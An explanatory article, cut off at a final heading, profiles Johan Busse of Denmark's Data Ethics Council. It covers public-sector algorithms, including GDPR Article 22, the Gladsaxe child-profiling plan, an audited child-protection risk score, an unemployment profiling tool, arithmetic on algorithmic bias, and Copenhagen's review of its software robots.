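# Johan Busse on algorithms, profiling and automated decisions in the Danish public sector

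## Who is Johan Busse, and what can the Data Ethics Council do?

Johan Busse is a Danish lawyer and the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), an independent body that advises ministers, parliament, public authorities and companies on the ethics of using data. For most of his time as chair he was also citizens' advisor (borgerrådgiver) in Copenhagen, a municipal officer who handles complaints against the city and checks whether it treats people lawfully. Danish municipalities decide who gets home care, who gets financial help and when a child needs protection. Over the past decade, some municipalities and the state have tried to use software for part of that work. The software scores citizens for risk, prepares decisions about them or makes the decisions itself. Busse has addressed the use of such software in both jobs.

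### Two posts at once

Copenhagen set up the office of the citizens' advisor (Borgerrådgiveren, which refers to both the officer and the office) in 2004, according to the office's annual report for 2024 (Borgerrådgiveren, 2025). The office was meant to improve dialogue between citizens and the city and to strengthen legal certainty (retssikkerhed), the protection people have through lawful, correct and reviewable decisions. By the spring of 2019, Busse had shared the daily running of the office with a colleague for about ten years, according to his letter in Københavns Kommune's *Ansøgning om orlov* (2019).

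That same spring he became chair of the new Data Ethics Council. Justitsministeriet's *Medlemmer af Dataetisk Råd* (2019), the Justice Ministry's list of members dated 3 April, gives his occupation as citizens' advisor in Copenhagen. He held both posts for about six years, apart from a leave of absence, though short accounts of his career can suggest that he held one after the other.

The leave allowed Busse to serve as an acting judge at the Eastern High Court for nine months from October 2019. The city council granted it, but a proposal to guarantee his return to the same post failed on a tied vote, 26 to 26, according to the minutes from Københavns Kommune (2019). The city was evaluating the office at the time, and its finance administration did not want to commit itself. Busse did continue in the post, and was still signing letters as citizens' advisor around June 2025.

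He left at some point between then and the end of the year, but the exact date is unclear. On 19 June 2025 the city council voted to abolish his post and merge the office with internal audit from 1 January 2026, as Borgerrådgiveren (2025) noted that August. By 18 April 2026, when Retspolitisk Forening, an association concerned with legal policy, gave him a prize for his work in Copenhagen, he was head of legal affairs at the Danish Institute for Human Rights (Olsen, *Johan Busse har modtaget Retspolitisk Forenings ærespris, KAFKAT*). He remained chair of the Data Ethics Council throughout, and its September press release, *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (Dataetisk Råd, 2026), quotes him in that role.

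### What the council can and cannot do

The government created the council in 2019, when public debate about data and algorithms was growing. The government reasoned that Denmark could gain a great deal from using data in caseworkers' decisions and in business, but only if citizens trusted the people who used it. The council's mandate therefore requires it to consider the benefits of new technology as well as citizens' rights, and even to help make responsible data use a selling point for Danish companies. The council says its work has two tracks, stirring public debate and supporting responsible use of data in companies and the public sector.

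The council began with twelve seats. The justice minister chose the chair after consulting the ministers for business and innovation. Each of the three ministers then picked three members, and parliament's Legal Affairs Committee nominated the remaining two. Practical or technical experience was to count most in the selection. The first members included executives from the telecoms company TDC and the Danish Medicines Agency, a union leader, two professors and the then director of the Institute for Human Rights, where Busse now works. Members serve four years and can have one further term, so Busse's chairmanship would end in spring 2027 if ministers keep to that rule.

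The council later gained a member from municipal management, Eik Møller, chief executive of Ballerup municipality. On joining, Møller told DK Nyt that digital solutions should help citizens as well as make staff more efficient, and that the need for good data ethics arises where those two aims meet.

The council is independent of the government, though staff from three ministries formed its secretariat at the start. It can make recommendations, comment and answer consultations, but it cannot forbid a system, fine an authority or decide a citizen's complaint. A municipality therefore breaks no rule by ignoring its advice. The mandate also bars the council from taking a position, even indirectly, on individual cases, or on whether anyone has complied with the law. It may still discuss a technology in general terms while a case about it is under way.

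Two other bodies have powers or casework that the council lacks. The Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) supervises compliance with data protection law and can order an authority to stop processing data. The Parliamentary Ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand) investigates whether public authorities follow the law and good administrative practice, and can criticise them and recommend changes. The Ombudsman's work now includes software. On 16 August 2026, Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026) wrote to Copenhagen about robots and a chatbot in building casework. In a separate letter, Folketingets Ombudsmand (2026) took up a system that orders and reads criminal-record certificates in the city's hiring cases.

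As municipal citizens' advisor, Busse dealt with individual cases and with the law, unlike in his council role. He could not give the administration orders in either post. In 2025 the advisor's office settled 1,111 cases through dialogue or mediation and completed only 12 formal investigations (Borgerrådgiveren, 2026).

Non-binding criticism sometimes works slowly and sometimes not at all. Copenhagen once refused for a year to pay a man his benefits because he had not named a bank account. The Ombudsman found that naming an account is voluntary and that the city must pay such people in another way. According to Borgerrådgiveren (2026), the city's employment administration still kept telling citizens that they had to name an account. The citizens' advisor recommended a change in October 2024, but the administration had not acted by December. Only at a meeting in January 2025 did it concede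 that its practice had not been good enough and say that it had changed the practice. A few months later, the city's children and youth administration did not act on a set of recommendations about pupils who refuse school, and the advisor's office could only tell the politicians.

### One application for one benefit

The rules that protect citizens against bad decisions are older than the software. At the prize ceremony for Busse, Julie Jeeg, a board member of the association, described a parent who had to take leave with an acutely ill child and applied for financial help. Frederiksberg municipality turned the parent away. Copenhagen took over the case and kept refusing, and the parent had to complain twice to the national appeals board. In Olsen's retelling, officials produced extracts of income data to prove that the parent did not qualify, but they had mistakenly counted an adjustment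 from an earlier income year as part of the relevant income. The parent spotted the error within minutes, but the head of the department could not see it. This is a critic's account and does not include the municipalities' side, but four basic rules of Danish administrative law apply to the case.

Each municipality needed a legal basis in statute (hjemmel) both to grant or refuse the help and to use the parent's income data. The parent also had a right to be heard. Before an authority decides against someone, it must show them any important facts that count against them and that they may not know it has, and let them comment. Here that fact was the income figure, and the parent was best placed to see that it was wrong.

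If the authority still refuses, it must state the rules and the main facts behind its refusal. Borgerrådgiveren uses a refusal without reasons as the standard example of an error that can affect whether a decision is lawful, rather than a lapse in service or casework quality. Complaints about such errors, the most serious kind, rose from 44 percent of the office's cases in 2023 to 54 percent in 2024.

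Finally, the parent could ask for access to the file and read the data extract. Borgerrådgiveren counted 31.7 percent more complaints about access in 2025 than in 2024. Only people with a grievance go to the office, so these figures give little evidence of how well the city treats everyone else.

If a program used the parent's age, work history and earlier benefits to estimate how long they would need support, that would be profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. If a caseworker reads the estimate, or a draft refusal, and then decides, the program is decision support. If the program compares the income figure with the legal limit and sends out the refusal without anyone deciding the case, the decision is fully automated, even though the program has only applied a simple fixed rule and done no profiling.

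The wrong income figure could have caused harm in any of these set-ups. People handled the real case throughout and still missed the error, so a human decision-maker does not guarantee a correct decision. But with a caseworker, the parent has someone to tell about the mistake before the refusal goes out.

### What Article 22 restricts

The main European rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to those that are fully automated. In July 2023 a parliamentary committee asked which Danish statutes expressly deal with such decisions in public administration. The justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, replied in October with Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 107 (Alm. del)* (2023).

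Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. "Solely" means without any human intervention. A refusal of financial help clearly has legal effects. On this reading, the article does not cover a profile that leads to no decision or a program that advises a caseworker who then decides.

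There is also a wide exception, since EU or national law may authorise fully automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards for the citizen. Justitsministeriet adds, from the regulation's preamble, that such a law should be clear, precise and foreseeable in its effects, and should expressly permit such decisions. One adequate safeguard would be a right to complain to a higher authority where a person handles the complaint. The ministry cites the laws on student grants, the collection of public debt, tax control and tax withheld from income as examples of Danish laws that already provide a basis for automated decisions.

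Danish lawyers disagreed about what happens when no such law exists. An official Danish report from 2017 treated Article 22 as a right to object, which the citizen has to invoke. A municipality could then automate the refusal and wait to see whether the parent protested. Thea Wisborg, in a 2023 dissertation on automated decisions in Danish administration, treated the article as a prohibition, which would mean the municipality could not automate the refusal unless one of the article's exceptions applied.

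Hummelgaard left the question to the EU Court of Justice, which then had a case pending about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023 the court took the stricter view that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies without anyone having to invoke it. It also held that an automated credit score is itself a decision under the article when a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it less clear when a system counts only as decision support. A system may fall under Article 22 even when a caseworker makes the final decision, if the caseworker nearly always follows the score, although the court's ruling concerned credit, not welfare.

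### Data ethics as Busse presents it

In October 2021 the council published a practical guide, Dataetisk Råd's *Dataetik*. In the foreword he signed, Busse writes that Denmark has come far with digitalisation and can and should use the opportunities it brings, as long as people keep the leading role. He thinks choices about technology are full of dilemmas and often have no single right answer, but that some answers are still better than others. For him, data ethics means looking beyond the immediate task to the consequences for people, and asking where a particular use of a technology is taking society.

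The rest of the guide is the council's collective work. The council distinguishes data ethics from law because what the law entitles you to do is not always good or right. It names ten values to consider: welfare, dignity, privacy, self-determination, equality, freedom, legal certainty, transparency, security and accountability. Several bear directly on the parent's case. Transparency means, among other things, that someone can explain and justify the patterns behind a result. Accountability means that it is clear at every stage which people answer for the consequences.

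The method has five steps. A project team identifies its data and its purpose, analyses the considerations for and against, weighs them, decides which count most, and keeps evaluating the consequences. Early on, the team has to ask whether the processing will end in an automatic decision about a citizen. Later questions include whether vulnerable people will benefit and how someone can correct information or appeal.

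Busse put more stress on rights when he introduced the council to parliament's digitalisation committee on 1 February 2023. In *En kort indkøring til Dataetisk Råd*, Busse (2023) describes data ethics as something that applies in the real world and secures "real people's rights" and their trust in authorities, companies and each other. He used Smitte|stop, the Danish Covid-19 contact-tracing app, as an example of ethical thinking from the outset. The council's priorities for 2023 included advice on generative AI such as ChatGPT, work on data-driven management and surveillance, and an ethical evaluation of the municipal "signature projects", which are publicly funded trials of AI.

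His attention to individual people fits his job at the time. In a November 2025 article for the newspaper Politiken, which Olsen quotes, he wrote that auditors see the world mostly in numbers, while citizens' advisors see it mostly in "language, details and human consequences".

But weighing interests against each other may not protect people's rights. A municipality could follow all five steps in good faith and still conclude that faster casework matters more than transparency, and the council has no power to overturn that result. However, the guide requires any use of data to stay within the law, so the weighing begins only once the legal duties are met. Letting the parent see and dispute the income figure is one of those duties, so no gain in efficiency can outweigh it.

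## What went wrong with profiling of children and the unemployed, and what does Busse say about bias?

The parent in the Frederiksberg case had applied for help and knew that officials were handling the application. Profiling can also cover people who haven't applied for anything. In the best-known Danish attempt, Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people outside Copenhagen, wanted to find small children at risk before anyone had reported a concern about them.

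### The Gladsaxe model

The idea grew out of a 2016 review of old cases. Staff found that they often identified struggling children only between the ages of eight and twelve, although several departments had each noticed something earlier. Kristensen (2022) based *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede* on municipal documents and 13 interviews with local politicians, directors and staff, so it is largely an insiders' account.

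Gladsaxe planned to combine information about the same people from different registers (samkøring). According to Ratner and Schrøder in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, the data would include parents' employment history, substance abuse, missed appointments with the dentist or health visitor, and earlier reports of concern. The head of child protection told them that the job centre might be the first to learn that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but that the information stayed there.

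Staff picked 44 possible risk indicators for children aged up to six, using research, ten old cases and colleagues' advice. The model would train on data about every child of that age in the municipality. It would compare children already known to be vulnerable with all the others to find which combinations of indicators went with vulnerability, and give a percentage risk for different groups of children. A caseworker would look at the results and either delete a case or ask the family for consent to open a proper one. If the family refused, the caseworker would have to delete the case.

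Newspapers described this as a points system. Kristensen calls that a misunderstanding, because the plan set no fixed number of points for each problem. Either way, the municipality would have made official risk estimates for families who had not asked for them.

Gladsaxe also lacked the legal basis to merge the data without citizens' consent, which privacy rules required. As a "free municipality" (frikommune), it could apply for exemptions from national law, and in September 2017 the local council approved an application by 24 votes to 1. The interior ministry liked the idea and rejected the application that December only because it wanted a general change in the law instead. This surprised the municipality's data scientist, who had expected the ministry to let one place test the model first.

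In March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in its plan against what it called ghettos. In that plan, early detection was partly a way to find minority children whose parents came from countries with "other parenting traditions". Heavy criticism followed in the press. The new Data Protection Act, passed in May, did not give Gladsaxe the permission it needed, but the minister for children still backed the project and work on the model continued.

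On 3 December 2018 thieves took four computers from the town hall. One held a spreadsheet with confidential information, including about 20,000 personal identity numbers. The spreadsheet was not directly connected to the model, but critics linked the two, and within two weeks one governing party withdrew its support. The steering group suspended the project in January 2019. Kristensen treats the theft as the trigger, while Ratner and Schrøder put more weight on the public controversy and the missing legal permission. The municipality never finished the model or put it into use.

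Gladsaxe had serious arguments for its plan. Its former chief executive spoke of a "double ethics", meaning that not using the data also raises an ethical question if a child comes to harm that the municipality could have foreseen. A family support team already contacted parents in similar situations, and the director for children and culture said several hundred families had taken part and none had refused. Managers also argued that the plan protected privacy, because only the computer would process everyone's data and staff would see only the few families it picked out. A former chair of the National Council for Children thought authorities should go further.

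The critics saw a computer going through everyone's data as surveillance in itself, and they also objected to the lack of transparency and the risk of misuse. Consent came only after the model had profiled the family. One Gladsaxe councillor feared that parents would turn the health visitor away if they thought a visit might put them in some category. That would have undermined the project's own aim, since health visitors are among the few professionals who see very small children at home. Kristensen also found that the municipality involved professional organisations late and citizens not at all.

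Neither study quotes Busse or the Data Ethics Council on Gladsaxe, so neither is evidence of what he thought about the case. The municipality had suspended the project before the council's first members began serving that spring.

### Three more attempts, and an audit

Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022, and found that none was fully implemented. Three of the four dealt with reports of concern (underretninger), which teachers, doctors and others send to the municipality when they worry about a child. Municipalities received 97,288 of these reports in 2015 and 138,099 in 2021, and have to assess each within 24 hours.

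Two municipalities, which the researchers do not name, started projects in 2019 and tried to avoid anything resembling Gladsaxe. One built a model to pick out urgent reports from about 7,000 a year. To avoid influencing caseworkers, it showed them the results only at weekly meetings, after they had set their priorities. The model was rather inaccurate and caseworkers did not trust it, but the municipality kept it running in the background to learn from it. The other municipality had a program search an inbox for reports and mark those with urgent wording. Staff treated it as a search function, and it began to mark emails wrongly. The municipality shut it down after a new manager asked what it cost and was told 40,000 kroner a year.

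In the remaining, more ambitious project, researchers at VIA University College and Aarhus University built a tool called Decision Support (Beslutningsstøtten), which gave each reported child a risk score from 1 to 10. Silkeborg and Hjørring municipalities tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara later obtained the formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024).

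The developers had trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. No register records maltreatment directly, so they used substitutes. A child counted as maltreated if, within six months of a report, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe report or started a preventive measure. The model was therefore partly predicting what officials would do. By law, preventive measures range from foster care to a place in a youth club, and the documentation does not make clear which ones counted.

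The formula is simple enough to write down:

raw score = 0.1175 + 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) / 4.83 + eight terms for earlier reports, the type of report, and past interventions and placements

Each extra year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score. One report of substance abuse by a parent adds about 0.146, as much as thirteen extra years of age. The developers then divided the raw scores into ten equally large groups, so a 10 meant that a child's score was in the top tenth, not that maltreatment was likely. Caseworkers saw only the number from 1 to 10, on a scale from green to red.

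Hansen and colleagues tested the formula on invented children. A newborn with a report of parental substance abuse scored 6, a 12-year-old with one less serious report scored 7, and a 17-year-old with no reports scored 8. The last profile is unrealistic, because the tool was for children whom someone had reported. But in a real case from the pilot, the tool also gave a young child a low score. A two-year-old with suspected neglect scored 1, while the caseworker had given the child a 9 and stood by it.

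In another case, a caseworker scored a 16-year-old who had committed a crime at 4, then raised the score to 8 after seeing the tool's 10. Caseworkers changed their score in 21 percent of cases after seeing the tool's. This may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves, although some of the changes could have been improvements. Nobody told the families that an algorithm had scored them.

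The auditors also found circular reasoning in the model's design. The model used severe reports to predict, among other things, further severe reports. If caseworkers used it, a high score could lead them to place a child in care, and the placement would then count as evidence that the score was right.

The auditors think the most likely source of the age bias is that authorities receive more reports about older children, partly because small children cannot easily tell anyone what is happening to them. The data also left out children whom nobody had reported. In a 2023 policy brief published by the Crown Princess Mary Center, two of the auditors and a colleague compared this to teaching an algorithm to recognise good apples by showing it only bad ones. The comparison overstates the problem, because the data did include reported children who had none of the three outcomes.

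A larger gap in the audit is that the auditors could not measure how often the tool was right. The developers declined to share their code and test results, and privacy rules prevented the auditors from seeing the training data. For an earlier version, the developers reported that the tool would rank a maltreated child above another child about 75 percent of the time. The auditors think this figure is too high, because information from the test data had leaked into the training.

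The law firm Poul Schmith had meanwhile concluded in *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol af Beslutningsstøtten* (2021) that municipalities could lawfully use the tool in casework, in a trial or permanently. The firm also described plans for a second pilot, in which caseworkers would see the data behind the score and what had raised or lowered it, because many had found the number alone useless. They would also see the score before making their final assessment, whereas in the first pilot they had made their own assessment first. A scholar of administrative law objected that caseworkers must consider in each case which information about a child they need, and that a standard data extract rules this out. The firm stood by its opinion in 2022, but the project team no longer thought the opinion solid enough and gave up testing on real cases.

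Such tools may still help. In a randomised trial outside Denmark, child injuries fell by 29 percent when child protection workers had algorithmic support (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). No Danish project got far enough to produce such evidence.

### A risk score for the newly unemployed

The state did put a profiling tool for unemployed people into operation. The national labour agency (Styrelsen for Arbejdsmarked og Rekruttering) had used it since late 2015 to estimate who would be out of work for more than six months. *Supplerende høringssvar over forslag til lov om en aktiv beskæftigelsesindsats* (2019), an opinion from the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, explains how the tool worked at the time.

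People who had just started receiving unemployment benefit could fill in a questionnaire on the state job portal about their education, why they had lost their job, how they planned to look for work and how they rated their chances. The tool added their age, their origin, how much of the past five years they had spent on public support, how much of the past year they had spent on unemployment benefit, and whether they had earned wages that year. It then compared them with people who had become long-term unemployed.

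Unemployed people in the high-risk group received a message saying that some people like them had taken a little longer to find work. It advised them to bring three to five specific vacancies to their first meeting at the job centre. The caseworker could also see the profiling result.

"Origin" followed Statistics Denmark's categories, which are based on a person's birthplace and their parents' birthplace and citizenship. Someone born and educated in Denmark could therefore count as having "non-Western origin". One user, a Danish citizen with a degree in political science, could not see why origin was relevant.

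Datatilsynet accepted the tool in July 2019. It reasoned that Article 22 did not apply because caseworkers made the decisions and the score was only one part of their assessment. It relied on the agency's description and did not examine what happened in job centres. It also called continuing evaluation crucial for avoiding unjustified differences in treatment. Four years later, the SCHUFA ruling made Datatilsynet's reasoning on Article 22 less secure.

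The Danish Institute for Human Rights (Institut for Menneskerettigheder), where Busse would work years later, used discrimination law to challenge the use of origin. In its complaint to the Equal Treatment Board, *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), it argued that "non-Western origin" amounted to ethnic origin. People in the high-risk group could face more frequent meetings and more compulsory activities, and could lose their benefit if they stayed away. The institute also thought it stigmatising for a caseworker to meet someone already labelled as a risk partly because of their ethnicity. Several job centres that tested the tool had dropped it for similar reasons.

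The agency argued that the tool was voluntary, merely supported the caseworker and had no direct effect on anyone's benefit. The institute replied that the questionnaire did not make clear that it was voluntary or that it used ethnic origin, and that nobody can validly consent to discrimination. The institute accepted that job centres may use statistics about groups to plan their general work, but objected to letting those statistics affect what a job centre demands of one person.

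In 2022 the board found that the tool did not discriminate unlawfully. Dataetisk Råd's press release of September 2026 gives this outcome but not the board's reasons. The council sees the case as an example of how what is lawful is not necessarily the same as what is ethically defensible. It did not say that the tool was unethical, and its mandate does not allow it to make that judgment.

### Four kinds of bias

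The release accompanied a short explainer on algorithmic bias that the council wrote with the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and a research centre on discrimination at Aarhus University. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an algorithm treats or misjudges groups of people. Aarhus University's *Algorithmic Bias*, which announces two conferences on the subject, gives women and men, young and old, and people of different ethnic backgrounds as examples.

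The council says bias can arise in four ways, from the use of data about groups and from differences in assessments, accuracy and types of error. An invented example shows how one can occur without another. Suppose a job centre uses a tool to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment in two groups of 1,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged | 160 | 320 |
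| Flagged and at risk | 80 | 160 |
| At risk but missed | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged but not at risk | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

These figures do not show whether the tool uses data about group membership. It might do so openly, as the labour agency's tool did with origin, or it might produce the same figures from something that differs between the groups, such as time spent on benefits. Removing origin from the inputs would end the first kind of bias, but not necessarily the others.

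The tool flags 16 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B. Whether that is unfair depends on whether people in group B really are twice as likely to be at risk.

Whether the tool is equally accurate for both groups depends on how one measures accuracy. Half of the flags are correct in each group, so a caseworker can trust a flag equally in either. But the tool judges 90 percent of group A correctly and 80 percent of group B, counting both the people it rightly flagged and those it rightly did not.

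The tool misses 20 percent of those at risk in each group. But people who are not at risk are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to group B.

This gap follows from the arithmetic, so no programmer has to intend it. The false-alarm rate equals the share of at-risk people the tool finds, times the number of wrong flags per correct flag, times the ratio of people at risk to people not at risk. That is 0.8 × 1 × 100/900, or 8.9 percent, for group A and 0.8 × 1 × 200/800, or 20 percent, for group B. If the first two factors are the same for both groups but the groups differ in risk, their false-alarm rates will differ as long as the tool wrongly flags some people.

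The job centre could try to close the gap by using a stricter threshold for group B. Lowering the false alarm rate there to 8.9 percent would mean cutting false alarms from 160 to about 71, but the stricter threshold would probably miss more of the 200 people who need help. The job centre could instead loosen the threshold for group A until its false alarm rate also reached 20 percent. Even if the tool then found all 100 people at risk in group A, only 36 percent of its flags there would be correct. This illustrates the council's point that removing one kind of bias can make another worse.

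Busse concludes that there is no simple way to remove bias, and that authorities and companies must understand which forms of bias they are choosing when they adopt an algorithm. In his view, the important question is usually which forms "we as a society are willing to live with", rather than whether an algorithm has bias.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point, because it shows that somebody has to choose, but not which choice is right. The right choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an offer of help that people can decline, a false alarm does them little harm and missing someone may be worse. If it leads to compulsory meetings and the threat of losing benefits, the 160 people in group B have a much stronger complaint. The choice also depends on numbers that may be wrong. The example assumes that 100 and 200 people are at risk, whereas the child protection tool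 had to infer risk from reports and official interventions, which are more common for older children.

Busse's wording does not make clear who "we" are. The people who are wrongly flagged may have little say in what society decides to accept, and the institute's complaint was based on the idea that some unequal treatment is not negotiable. His demand that authorities know which biases they are accepting is easier to apply. In Silkeborg and Hjørring, the age bias became public only after a magazine had a science student examine the model, about two years after caseworkers had tried it on real children.

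## What did Busse find when he examined Copenhagen's own software?

As citizens' advisor, Busse could open an investigation without a complaint. In May 2022 he began asking how Copenhagen protected people's legal certainty when it used robots and AI in casework. Borgerrådgiveren (2023) told the city's politicians that this was a priority because software that doesn't follow the basic rules of administrative law can "mass-produce" violations of citizens' rights. If a program omits the step of asking for a person's comments, for example, it wrongs everyone whose case goes through it.

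Busse planned to get an overview first and then look closely at selected systems. He published the overview in March 2024 as Borgerrådgiveren's *Retssikkerhed ved udvikling og brug af robotter i sagsbehandlingen*.

### What the investigation covered

The city's seven departments gave Busse a list, updated in August 2022, of the systems they were using. It listed 82 software robots, 7 systems that used AI and 35 that produced information for managers. He also asked the departments what they did to check the effect on citizens' rights before developing or using such systems.

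He did not test any of the systems. He also left out data protection, which was another officer's job, and the ordinary case-management systems where much of the casework takes place. The investigation therefore mainly covers the city's procedures and does not show that any system on the list broke the law.

Most of the robots did routine work. They moved information between systems, filed documents, kept track of vacant places in municipal services and sent out receipts. Some came closer to deciding a case. One worked out whether an unemployed person who had applied for holiday was entitled to it, and how many days they had left.

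Busse classified three of the AI systems as casework. They assessed agreements, checked certificates for people who work with children, and processed employees' resignations. He classified the other four as decision support. Two sorted emails and post, one compared documents in building cases, and one estimated the risk that someone would drop out of education. Estimating that risk is profiling, but Busse did not examine what data the system used or what a high score led to.

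Some of the systems appeared to link data from different registers. For these, Busse referred the departments to a digital tool that the Data Ethics Council released in 2023. It helps an authority work through the risks of a particular data link and decide how senior the person approving it should be. The council recommends the tool for every such link in the public sector, and as a checklist for other projects.

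### How a program could breach a right

Busse drew up a table of possible faults and the rights they would breach. He made clear that the faults were invented examples, not findings about Copenhagen.

One issue is the right to be heard. An automated process could reach a decision before the citizen has had a chance to comment on the information in the case. In such a process, the parent in the Frederiksberg case would have seen the wrong income figure only after the refusal.

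A robot could also make decisions automatically where the law does not allow it. The city would then lack a legal basis, even if every decision were otherwise correct. An AI system could produce a refusal that nobody can explain well enough to meet the duty to give reasons. A robot could fail to store the signature of the person who decided the case, and the citizen could not then check whether that person had a conflict of interest.

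### The dispute over algorithms

The seven departments responded jointly to a draft on 8 February 2024. They objected that Busse gave the impression that all robots use algorithms. They said that a robot that automates steps on an employee's screen does not necessarily use algorithms or AI, and that the difference affects which law applies.

Busse replied that an algorithm is a sequence of rules or instructions, so every software robot runs on one. But he did not think the definition mattered, because the rules on hearing citizens, giving reasons and granting access to files apply whatever technology an authority uses. The departments' apparent misunderstanding worried him, because staff who believe these rules do not cover a robot may leave them out when they build it.

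Busse was right about administrative law, but some other rules do depend on the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, and the departments may have had laws like it in mind. They also wrote in their letter that the city must check the legality of any new technology under all legislation, including administrative law. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of a misunderstanding than Busse made it out to be.

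The departments also pointed out that the material dated from August 2022 and the field was developing fast, a fair objection since the list predated ChatGPT's release. They said they were updating the guidelines for desktop robots, and that the city's procurement process already included questions about legal basis and access to files. Busse answered that those questions covered only two of the fifteen central rights on his list. The departments added that experienced caseworkers took part through the city's knowledge centre for AI, to which lawyers with expertise in administrative law were permanently attached.

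The city's own rules supported Busse on one point. Its guidelines for data science required project teams to use a checklist from KL (the association of Danish municipalities) and the government's legal adviser. The checklist recommends involving the municipality's citizens' advisor early in a project, but nobody involved Busse.

### A "serious concern" and five recommendations

Busse concluded that the city's guidelines dealt at length with organisation, efficiency and data protection, but were "very vague and indirect" about citizens' other rights. Some departments had given him very sparse answers. He wrote that this raised "serious concern" about whether the city had taken enough account of citizens' rights when it developed robots and, to some extent, AI. He acknowledged that he could not determine from the investigation whether the city had done enough.

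He had no doubt that the city employed people with the right expertise, but thought it did not involve them enough. He also warned that an error affecting many citizens could leave the city facing claims for repayment or compensation. He recommended that the departments should:

- continue to prefer decision support to full automation in processes that directly affect citizens
- consider how to do more to avoid violating citizens' rights when they develop and use robots and AI
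- consider giving those rights a more prominent place in the guidelines
- bring experienced caseworkers into projects early, and make this a requirement if it was not already the practice
- involve the citizens' advisor, as the existing guidelines already recommended.

Busse asked the finance department for a joint reply before he decided whether to investigate further. The departments had already promised to discuss how to involve his office.

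### Does a caseworker catch the errors?

According to Busse, almost all the systems worked as decision support, because a caseworker still made the final decision or chose what to do with the output. He called this a human filter and thought it generally suited to correcting errors before they harmed anyone.

He added in a footnote that caseworkers usually need training in the tool to correct it, and that they may still miss errors because they are busy or because of automation bias. Borgerrådgiveren's *Handout*, the short briefing for the city's politicians, includes the reassuring point about the filter but omits this qualification.

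Two months earlier, Busse had signed the summary of a much more doubtful report on how employers use data about their staff. In it, Dataetisk Råd (2024) concluded that the ethical advantages and drawbacks of decision support have to be judged case by case.

The council gives the usual argument for keeping a person involved, that person and software each catch some of the other's mistakes. It then gives several reasons this may fail. One is that people are inconsistent and may judge similar cases differently for no good reason. It cites research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on New York judges who decide whether to jail people before trial. The researchers estimated that following an algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail by 42 percent without more crime or more defendants absconding.

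People may also trust software too much, or too little once they have seen it make a mistake. Changing when they see the result does not necessarily help. They may stay too close to it if they see it before judging the case, and dismiss it if it contradicts a judgment they have already made. The developers of the child protection tool in Silkeborg and Hjørring faced the same choice when they planned their second pilot, in which caseworkers would see the score earlier.

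As an invented example, suppose a caseworker working alone would get 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a program would get 10 different cases wrong. If the caseworker always recognises which answer is right, there are no errors. If the caseworker keeps their own wrong answer in the first 10 cases and accepts the program's wrong answer in the other 10, there are 20 errors, twice as many as either would make alone. The council therefore suggests testing how often people alone, software alone and the two together get decisions wrong.

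Busse's recommendation is consistent with the council's report if decision support is only a starting point and the city checks that it works. But none of his five recommendations includes that check, so the departments could follow all of them without finding out how often caseworkers overrule a program.

The council mentions that keeping a person involved can also make it easier to hold someone responsible, and that some people may feel safer or more respected when a human decides. These are good reasons for Busse's preference in welfare cases, even where the software is more accurate. But his reassurance about the city's systems depended on the filter catching errors, and these reasons are not evidence that it does.

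### The complaints that followed

In May 2024 Busse made digital systems the main theme of his annual report for 2023. Borgerrådgiveren had found that departments increasingly blamed IT when something went wrong, and often said they could not correct errors in the system.

In one case, a person on cash assistance received a letter that called their benefit "ydelsesart", or "type of benefit". A program should have replaced the word with the name of the benefit. The system came from an outside supplier and contained 200 standard letters for the employment department, 169 of which were part of automated processes. The department could not search for other people who had received letters with the same error, but Busse assumed there could be hundreds or thousands.

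The supplier changed the wording to "your help". In its annual report for 2025, Borgerrådgiveren still recommended naming the actual benefit, because people might not understand the letter and the city might then fail in its duty to give reasons. Busse had also questioned whether the department had a legal basis for making automatic decisions in this type of case, and the report's recommendations do not settle that question.

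Another case involved a guardian who managed the affairs of a man in supported housing. The billing system could not handle guardians, so it sent the bills to the man's own digital mailbox. The guardian first heard of each bill when a reminder arrived with a fee, because the reminder system could handle guardians. The city eventually found a workaround for this man and promised to refund the fees, but the supplier could not say when it would fix the system.

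The most extensive error concerned what people pay for stays in homeless shelters and crisis centres. The city council had changed the guideline, with effect from 2021, for how much money residents should have left for themselves, but nobody in the social services department had updated the figure in its calculations. One man noticed and, by his own account, sent 11 reminders before he went to Busse. The department then had to reopen about 680 decisions because people might have paid too much. Employees had known of a general problem with these payments since at least the spring of 2022. The department partly blamed the move to a new IT system for its wider difficulties with payments.

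These cases support Busse's argument that one error can affect many people. They are weaker evidence about the 82 robots, because the system that wrote the letters was outside his investigation and he does not connect the other cases to anything on the list. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Vurderingsstyrelsens automatiske robotløsning førte til fejl* (2025) gives a clearer example from the state, where an automatic robot caused errors at the agency that values property for tax. The Ombudsman stressed that an automated system depends directly on the quality of the information it receives.

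Busse recommended that the city take full responsibility for its IT systems, even when they fail, and that employees be able to report harmful side effects without risk to themselves. He also warned that the city becomes vulnerable if, as it automates, it gives up its manual procedures and the skills needed to carry them out.

### The Ombudsman takes up the question

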